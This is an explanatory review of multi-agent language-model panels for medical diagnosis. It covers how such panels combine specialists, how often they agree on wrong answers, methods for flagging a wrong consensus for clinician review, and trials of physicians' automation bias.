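A synthesiser that guessed at random would also give wrong answers to most of the questions its specialists got right, and the trained model clearly did not do that. The final stage of training, on questions where every specialist was wrong, raised overall accuracy by two to three points on three image sets and lowered it by 0.7 points on SLAKE. So the model became more willing to contradict a wrong panel, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere.

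It is less clear whether the whole system is better than one strong model. With three copies of o3 as specialists, it averaged 73.0% over five image sets, but the comparison includes no score for o3 alone. With three copies of GPT-4o, it averaged 70.9%, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o with self-consistency. The GPT-4o panel scored higher on the three sets that supplied the training questions (72.8% to 69.9%) but lower on the other two (68.1% to 70.3%). The trained synthesiser seems to have learned something specific to certain kinds of questions, so a hospital with different cases might have to retrain it.

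### Passing on a list of possible mistakes

Someone who can't train a synthesiser can still give it better material. Bao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise-aware Multi-LLM Recruitment and Collaboration for Medical Decision-Making*, did this with two layers of agents. They began with 13 freely downloadable models and recorded how accurately each one answered MedQA questions in nine medical departments and at three levels of difficulty. When a new question arrives, one model classifies it and the program scores every candidate:

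$$S = 0.7\,A_{\text{department}} + 0.3\,A_{\text{difficulty}}$$

The two terms in each candidate's score are its past accuracy in that department and its past accuracy at that level. The four candidates with the highest scores join the panel and answer separately, each with a confidence figure. The highest-ranked of the four then lists possible mistakes in all the answers, including its own. In the second layer, the four models receive the question, the first answers and the list of possible mistakes, and answer again. A final model merges the results.

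The published example shows both the value of the list and its weakness. A 38-year-old woman has widespread pain, poor sleep and tender points, which suggest fibromyalgia. She also has a history of anxiety, for which paroxetine had worked well. In the first layer, two models chose paroxetine, the correct answer, and two chose gabapentin. The models that chose gabapentin had the two highest confidence figures once past accuracy was included, so a weighted vote would have selected gabapentin. The judge had itself chosen gabapentin, but in its list it marked that answer as a mistake because guidelines recommend drugs like paroxetine as the first treatment. All four models then chose paroxetine.

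When the judge reviewed the second answers, it called paroxetine the right choice but rejected the claim that guidelines recommend such drugs first. The judge had used that same claim in the list that steered the agents to the right answer. The judge's printed prompt contains the agents' answers but not the question, so the judge may also miss any detail of the case that the answers leave out.

On 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, the full system scored 74.5%, compared with 72.9% without the list of mistakes. On 655 questions from an Israeli licensing exam for medical specialists, it scored 71.9% with the list and 70.2% without. The list added about a dozen correct answers on each exam. The choice of models mattered more. When Bao and colleagues recruited the four best models overall, instead of the four best for the particular department and difficulty, the scores fell to 69.4% and 67.9%.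 A third layer of agents also lowered the scores, partly because the replies began to stray from the required format.

The system makes about a dozen calls per question, and Bao and colleagues did not compare it with self-consistency using a similar number of calls. The system's list of mistakes is most useful when the agents disagree, since the judge can then compare their arguments. If all four agents agree on a wrong answer, the judge has to find an error it has just made itself.

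Retrieval helps more with shared errors. A program can search for relevant documents or solved cases, add them to the prompts of a generalist and a specialist agent, and check the two agents' answers before combining them. This requires no training and can supply a fact that none of the agents used. The benefit depends on what the search finds, and the check may miss the same errors the agents miss.

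### Panels of different models

Agents are less likely to share an error if their models come from different companies. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, tested this with MAC, the design in which a supervisor questions the panel and gives the final decision. A mixed team had OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while other teams had three copies of one of these models. The supervisor in the main tests was o4-mini. The agents had no assigned specialties, and they produced ranked lists of diagnoses without being given options.

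The mixed team's advantage was clearest on a set of 40 rare-disease cases, where its top ten diagnoses included the right one in 65% of cases, compared with 57.5% for the best team of copies and 47.5% for the best single model. On 165 difficult case reports from medical journals, the mixed team put the right diagnosis first in 60 cases, compared with 59 for the three copies of o4-mini.

Copies of the same model sometimes did worse together than one did alone. On 88 rare-disease cases, a single Gemini model had the right diagnosis in its top ten 70.5% of the time. A team of three Gemini agents did so only 59.1% of the time, even though the agents discussed the cases and had a supervisor model from another company.

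The mixed team also missed some diagnoses that the single model or the team of copies got right. Outside the 40-case set, these made up between 6.8% and 14.1% of all cases. Yuan and colleagues attribute these losses to agents that converged on the same wrong diagnosis and outvoted a correct one, a danger they call the "consensus trap". On the 88 cases, the mixed team gained as many correct diagnoses as it lost relative to the o4-mini team.

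Mixing models makes a shared error less likely, but the panel can still lose a correct minority answer. There may even be more chances for this to happen, since a mixed panel more often contains one model that is right while the other two are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues' mixed panel lost most of its advantage after a single exchange, which is a reason to record the first votes in mixed panels too. Yuan and colleagues did not test simply combining the three models' separate lists, so we don't know whether the conversation itself helped.

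Diversity can also lower accuracy if it brings in a weaker model. In Xia and colleagues' image tests, three copies of o3 averaged 73.0%, while two copies of o3 with a smaller medical model averaged 71.3%. Combinations probably work best when their members are good at different things.

### Specialists trained on different data

HetMedAgent, described in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), takes that idea further by using models trained for specialist tasks instead of general language models assigned specialist roles. It pairs GPT-4o with two small models, one trained to interpret reports of heart ultrasound scans and the other to interpret images of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Each small model writes its findings in words, and GPT-4o combines them with the patient's history.

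The test used 613 real cases from 514 heart patients, while most tests in this field rely on exam questions. The system had to predict whether a patient would be admitted to hospital within 180 days, whether heart failure would be the reason, and how severe the episode would be. The table gives the average AUROC over these three tasks, a measure of how well the system separates patients with one outcome from patients with the other.

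| | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.671 |
| GPT-4o with the ECG specialist | 0.734 |
| GPT-4o with the ultrasound specialist | 0.752 |
| GPT-4o with both | 0.798 |

The general model was the same in every row, and the specialists are thousands of times smaller than a large language model, so extra computing can't explain the gain. MedAgents averaged 0.755 with the same patient data. Training gave the specialists an ability that GPT-4o lacked, and that ability can correct an error that any number of GPT-4o personas would share. SmartX's *Towards generalizable AI in medicine via Generalist–Specialist Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a general model combines specialists' signals with its own knowledge to make the final decision.

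The advantage may not extend to every product marketed as a specialist. In an NYU Langone study reported by JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, general frontier models outperformed specialised medical language models from UpToDate and OpenEvidence on three measures. Those products work with text, which general models handle well. A trained ECG model is more useful as long as general models read ECGs badly, and GPT-4o is much weaker than the general models of December 2026.

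HetMedAgent's rule for weighing its specialists could also work against a correct minority. The prompt to GPT-4o lists each specialist's findings with a weight, which simplifies to

$$w_i = \frac{c_i(1-\delta_i)}{\sum_j c_j(1-\delta_j)}$$

Here $c_i$ is specialist $i$'s confidence, and $\delta_i$ measures how much its findings differ in meaning from the others'. With two specialists, this difference is the same for both, so the $\delta$ terms cancel and the weights depend only on confidence. The weights raised the average AUROC by 2.1 points over equal weighting, but in this experiment that gain can't have come from how they handle conflict.

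With three specialists, the formula would penalise whichever one disagreed. Suppose all three are equally confident, two give identical findings, and the third has a similarity of zero to both. The formula gives $\delta = 0.25$ for the two that agree and $\delta = 0.5$ for the third. Their weights are 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%, so the dissenter gets less than a third of the weight, even if it is the only one that noticed the problem. Wang, Hu and colleagues leave tests with more than two specialists to future work. To protect a correct minority, a designer could drop $\delta$ from the weights and use disagreement only as a reason to have a clinician review the case, which HetMedAgent already does in a separate step.

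## Detecting a wrong consensus and referring it to a clinician

Referring a case to a clinician helps only if the system detects that its panel may be wrong and the clinician then catches the mistake. Doctors often accept wrong advice from software, even after training in how to question it. An error presented to them without any sign of doubt therefore has a fair chance of reaching the patient.

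### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation with too little checking. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate the models' output critically. For each case, they could consult or ignore a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

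Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, graded the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with planted errors scored 73.3% and the other group 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the three sound recommendations did no harm, an average loss of 14 points over six cases means an average loss of about 28 points on the three cases with flawed recommendations.

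The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT. The comparison group received error-free advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice. The trial also used only one model's recommendation, so it can't show whether doctors would trust a unanimous panel more than a single model.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of the mammograms correctly, down from 82.3%. The accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

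### What the log of a discussion reveals

ProbeGuard, the program introduced in *Unanimously Wrong* (October 2026), tries to decide which answers a system should return and which it should refer to a clinician. It runs on top of an existing system in which one model, Qwen3-8B in the main tests, answers the same question eight times. All eight answers are sampled from one prompt that calls the model a medical assistant, without specialist personas or a synthesiser. If the answers differ, the system searches a medical library for documents on the disputed point and answers again, for up to eight rounds, stopping as soon as all eight answers agree.

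The results may still apply to the first votes of a simulated panel. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on MedQA, agreement among three personas' first votes predicted errors with an AUROC of 66.9–69.2, compared with 66.7–70.7 for agreement among three ordinary step-by-step answers without personas. So before any exchange, personas on one model behave much like repeated samples. This may not hold for votes cast after an exchange or by different models.

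ProbeGuard first computes 34 measurements from the system's log. These include the average level of agreement over the rounds, how often the leading answer changed, how long a minority answer had at least one supporter, and whether the searches were still finding new documents. The way agreement formed helps predict whether an answer is wrong. Answers on which all eight samples agreed immediately were wrong 13.4% of the time, while those settled in the fourth round were wrong 58.2% of the time.

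A score built from these measurements separated wrong answers from right ones on MedQA with an AUROC of 0.696, compared with 0.512 for final agreement. That comparison overstates the score's advantage, because the system stops at unanimity and its later prompts instruct the model to answer "towards lower entropy" (with less uncertainty). Agreement in the first round alone reached 0.677, so the rest of the log added only about 0.02. With Llama-3.1-8B, the rest of the log added more, raising the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.825.

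When all eight samples agree in the first round, there is no discussion to analyse. This happened on 746 MedQA questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of them.

| Question set | Unanimous in the first round | Wrong, of the unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

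The result in the last row is partly due to testing a small model on very hard questions, where its overall accuracy was close to guessing. A panel using a stronger model would probably agree unanimously on a wrong answer less often. But a hospital that used unanimity as its only safety check could not tell from the votes whether its questions were more like those in the first row or the last.

### Checking the reasons behind a unanimous vote

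For these questions ProbeGuard compares the reasons given with the eight answers. The idea is that samples which know the answer will cite the same mechanism, while samples that share a mistake will each invent their own justification. A fixed rule picks the concluding sentences from each explanation. A small language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another then compares every pair. If $e_{ij}$ is the probability that conclusion $i$ implies conclusion $j$, the score is

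$$\text{support} = \text{average over all pairs of } \min(e_{ij}, e_{ji})$$

Because the score is the smaller of the two probabilities, a pair scores high only if each conclusion implies the other. If "the cause is *Pasteurella*" implies "the cause is a bacterium" with probability 0.95, but the reverse has probability 0.10, the pair scores 0.10.

This test was weak, with an AUROC of 0.587 on MedQA and 0.613 on the medical questions of MMLU-Pro. One of the published examples suggests why. A patient who has been in hospital for a week after a stroke develops a fever and a cough with pus, and a scan shows a new area of pneumonia. All eight samples answered *Streptococcus pneumoniae* and gave the same reason, that it is the usual cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital. None accounted for the week in hospital, which makes *Staphylococcus aureus*, the correct answer, more likely. Samples that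 share a misconception can evidently give the same reason for a wrong answer, so consistent reasons are poor evidence that the answer is right.

Wang and Yang (2026) found in *The Consistency Illusion* that agents in a debate can agree on an answer while their reasoning conflicts. The answer may still be correct, so conflicting reasoning only justifies checking it.

### Searching for evidence against the answer

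The other test for unanimous answers looks for outside information. The model writes two to four search queries that could challenge the consensus, and the system retrieves up to eight documents. The model then answers eight more times with those documents in the prompt. The prompt adds that a devil's advocate doubts the consensus, but it also tells the model not to change its answer "unless the evidence genuinely warrants it". The keep rate is the share of new answers that repeat the old one:

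$$\kappa = \frac{\text{new answers that match the consensus}}{8}$$

If six of the eight new answers match the original, the keep rate is 0.75. In the pneumonia case, one query was about the common causes of pneumonia caught in hospital after a stroke. With the documents from that query, all eight new answers switched to *Staphylococcus aureus*, so the keep rate was 0. On a question about an antibody that stops bacteria sticking to mucous membranes, the original answer was right, and all eight new answers kept it even though one query was a direct search for evidence against it.

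Most wrong answers were harder to overturn. On MedQA, the counter-evidence overturned 14 of the 100 wrong consensuses (14.0%) and about 27 of the 646 right ones (4.2%). A consensus counted as overturned if the most common new answer differed from the old one. A clinician who received only the overturned cases would find an error in about one of every three, compared with one in seven or eight among all the unanimous answers. The other 86 wrong answers would not be flagged.

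The program should refer an overturned case to a clinician rather than adopt the new answer, because by these counts adopting it would have fixed at most 14 answers and spoiled 27. Across the three main question sets, counter-evidence overturned 14.0–26.5% of wrong consensuses and 3.3–5.5% of right ones, so about three quarters or more of the wrong ones survived. The other models differed in how easily they changed their answers. Llama-3.1-8B dropped up to 54.2% of its wrong consensuses, but also up to 28.3% of its right ones.

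The search depends on the same model that made the mistake. The model has to generate a query that leads away from its own answer, then identify the relevant results. In the pneumonia case, the clue was already in the question, so the query only had to draw attention to it. If the model lacks knowledge of an alternative, it may never search for it.

Combined, the keep rate and the support score had an AUROC of 0.685 on the unanimous MedQA questions. The average probability that the model had assigned to its own words while answering takes much less computation and did almost as well by itself, at 0.680. Combining all three raised the AUROC to 0.730. The search and the new answers took a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds for the original answers, so a hospital could first check whether the average probability is enough. It would have to test this on its own model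 and cases, because on all MedQA questions together the average probability had an AUROC of 0.400, which is worse than chance.

### Setting a threshold with a bounded error rate

The last step turns the scores into a rule for when to answer. ProbeGuard sorts questions into three groups: those with immediate unanimity, those that reached agreement later, and those that never did. It refers the whole last group to a clinician. For each of the others, it looks for a threshold above which the system may answer, with the guarantee

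$$P(\text{error rate among answered questions} \le \alpha) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable error rate, and $\delta$, set at 5%, is the accepted chance of choosing a threshold whose error rate exceeds this limit. If many hospitals each chose a threshold from their own sample of questions, at least 95% of them would have an error rate within the limit.

To find the threshold, the program uses calibration questions, whose correct answers are known. It tries 20 thresholds in each of the two groups. For each one, it counts the errors above the threshold and calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were exactly $\alpha$. Because any of the 40 thresholds could pass by luck, the program accepts one only if that probability is at most 0.05/40, or 0.00125.

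Suppose the limit is 15% and 100 calibration questions lie above a threshold. If the true error rate were 15%, the probability of five or fewer wrong answers would be about 0.0016, which is slightly too high, so the threshold passes only with four errors or fewer (4%). With 200 questions, it passes with up to 15 errors (7.5%). More calibration data therefore allow the system to answer more questions without weakening the guarantee.

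On MedQA with a 15% limit, the rule answered 55.3% of the unanimous questions, on average over 50 random splits of the data, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. For all 746 questions, this would mean about 413 answers, 37 of them wrong. The other 333 questions would go to clinicians, who would find a wrong answer on 63, compared with about 45 if the same number of questions were sent at random. With the rule, clinicians would review more than five questions for each error they found.

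The 15% limit is also loose, since the unanimous answers were wrong only 13.4% of the time before any screening. With more calibration questions from the same exam, the rule could let the panel answer 89.2% of the unanimous questions at that limit, but only 21.9% at a limit of 10%.

The guarantee assumes that future questions resemble the calibration questions. When the designers pooled questions from MedQA and MMLU-Pro, no threshold passed at any limit they tried. Even within one exam, the limit applies to the average, not to each specialty. Among the unanimous answers to emergency-medicine questions, 26.2% were wrong, and the rule's error rate in that specialty was 19.1%, above the 15% limit. The sample was only 42 questions, but the result is a good reason for an emergency department not to use a threshold set for the rest of its hospital.

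### Why one devil's advocate failed and another seemed to work

The devil's-advocate instruction did nothing without documents. The designers tested its contribution by running all 746 unanimous MedQA questions again under different conditions.

| Instruction | Documents | Wrong consensuses overturned | Right consensuses overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | Counter-evidence | 14.0% | 4.2% |
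| Devil's advocate | None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Devil's advocate | Unrelated to the question | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Neutral | Counter-evidence | 12.0% | 3.6% |

This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' results. Their Catfish Agent raised the number of correct answers from 36 to 50 out of 100 by objecting to the panel's reasoning. Several differences between the experiments could explain this, and evidence supports some of these explanations.

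The Catfish names another answer and argues for it, whereas the instruction in *Unanimously Wrong* did neither. In one published case, a woman 28 weeks pregnant had a suspected blood clot in her lung. The moderator chose a CT scan of the lung arteries. The Catfish objected that the radiation could harm the fetus and proposed a ventilation-perfusion scan, which compares airflow with blood flow in the lungs. The moderator switched to that scan, which was counted as the correct answer. The Catfish's argument was doubtful, because the fetus receives a very small dose from either scan. The ventilation-perfusion scan mainly spares the mother's breast tissue.

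Naming a specific alternative does lead language models to change their answers, even when the alternative is wrong. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer questions from MMLU. After each right answer, they showed the model a short argument for a wrong option and asked the question again. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their right answers, and GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. One-sentence arguments changed answers about as often as ten-sentence ones. Hao and colleagues found a similar effect on answers that agents had kept when they reconsidered alone. The agents changed 29.3% of these to a peer's answer after seeing only which answers their peers gave.

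So a dissenter with a specific proposal can probably change answers that a general call for doubt can't. But the models in *Who Flips?* were abandoning right answers. The Catfish's usefulness therefore depends on both its persuasiveness and how many answers were wrong to begin with.

The panel without a Catfish got 36% of its hard questions right, while the unanimous answers in the ProbeGuard test were 86.6% right. If a challenge overturned 14% of wrong answers and 4.2% of right ones on both sets, then among 100 hard questions it would overturn about nine wrong answers and one or two right ones, for a net gain of up to seven correct answers. Among the 746 unanimous answers, it would cause a net loss of at least 13. The same dissenter could therefore look helpful on one set and harmful on the other.

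The panels also differed in how settled their answers were. A Catfish panel can begin divided, and the right answer may already be among its agents' first votes. The agents also get extra turns, in which they may change a disputed answer without outside influence. On each of the 746 questions, the model had just given the same answer eight times. Asking again would mostly produce that answer, which fits the zeros in the table. Extra turns may therefore account for part of the Catfish's gain, but they could do little for a panel that is unanimous and wrong.

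The wording of the prompt in *Unanimously Wrong* may also have mattered, because it warned the model against changing its answer without good evidence. A more aggressive instruction might have overturned some answers, but not necessarily the wrong ones.

Results on hospital records are mixed. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) used 2,000 discharge summaries from a Boston hospital, with the diagnoses hidden. The models had to pick each patient's real diagnoses from a list that also contained false ones. One method added a critic that challenged the first answer. Another added a judge that chose among several candidate answers but was not assigned to object to them. The table shows the share of patients for whom the chosen diagnoses matched the record exactly.

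| Model | Single agent | With a devil's advocate | With a judge | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.3% | 57.2% | 57.4% | 66.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 60.5% | 47.5% | 47.9% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.6% | 65.5% | 56.2% | 58.1% |

The devil's advocate helped two of the models and hurt the third. With Llama and GPT-OSS, it had almost the same effect as the judge, so the extra review seems to have mattered more than the opposition. Only Gemma did clearly better with a devil's advocate than with a judge. This makes it hard to recommend a devil's advocate in general, even for panels that have not yet agreed.

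Researchers could separate the explanations by giving the same challenges to split and unanimous panels. One group of panels would only answer again, another would receive a general instruction to doubt, and others would receive either an argument for a named alternative or a retrieved document. Researchers should count the right answers lost as well as the wrong ones corrected.

### What to show the clinician

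A warning helps only if it changes what the clinician does. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi and colleagues gave 72 physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and the average rating from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

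That is encouraging, although the trial can't show which part of the display helped. The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look better than it would be in practice. A person inserted them, so there was no particular reason to expect the three rating models to share them. When a panel is unanimously wrong, other models often make the same mistake, and a traffic light based on those models could show green for a wrong answer. A fair test would use errors that a panel had really made and agreed on.

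Explanations are a weaker safeguard than they seem. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a trial of AI advice on medical images in which clinicians' accuracy was 61.7% with systematically biased advice and 63.9% when that advice came with an explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bokov and colleagues cite another study in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained substantial errors. A long report from five simulated specialists might have the same effect, since it gives clinicians more reasons to agree.

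Physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. When a case is referred, the interface should therefore collect the clinician's own assessment before showing the panel's answer, at least when there is time. Showing the answer first may undo much of the benefit of referring the case.

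After that, the screen could show the first votes, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend, with a note that they come from copies of one model. It should not present a final "3 of 3 agree" as a measure of confidence. It should also show any abstentions. In Lu and colleagues' own system, each specialist can vote to keep a diagnosis, reject it or remain neutral, so an addiction specialist need not give an opinion on a narrowed artery. Counting neutral votes as agreement would hide how few agents had judged the question.

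The most useful item is probably a specific finding that the clinician can check. In the pneumonia case, it could be one line, "The cough began after a week in hospital," with a link to a document on hospital-acquired infections. The clinician could compare this with the patient's chart in seconds, whereas eight transcripts would take minutes to read and would all repeat the same mistake. The screen should present the finding as a challenge, not a correction, because counter-evidence overturned more right answers than wrong ones on MedQA.

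The ProbeGuard paper proposes sending the documents and the record of dissent with each referred question, but it does not test whether clinicians find them useful. Workload could also undermine the plan. About 81% of the referred unanimous answers would be right, by the estimate for MedQA. Clinicians who see about four correct answers for every wrong one may start approving them all quickly, much as the radiologists came to trust a system whose first ten suggestions were correct.

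### Evidence from hospitals

None of these detection results comes from a panel working in a hospital. The ProbeGuard tests used exam questions, the physicians in both trials diagnosed written cases, and Lu and colleagues used records of patients who had already gone home. Bokov and colleagues name one deployed multi-agent system, CLARITY, which routes patients, supports consultations and helps decide how urgent a case is. They give no error rate for it, and its use alone is not evidence that its consensus is reliable.

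Useful hospital data would have to include cases on which the panel agreed. A hospital that checks only split votes will miss the unanimous errors, and its published error rate will be too low. An automated auditor like the one Zhu and colleagues built can search the logs for suspicious cases, but it may miss the same errors as the panel. Clinicians would also need to review a random sample of unanimous cases, preferably before seeing the panel's answers. If 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong, as on MedQA, a sample of 200 would contain about 27 errors and would give the error rate to within about five percentage points.
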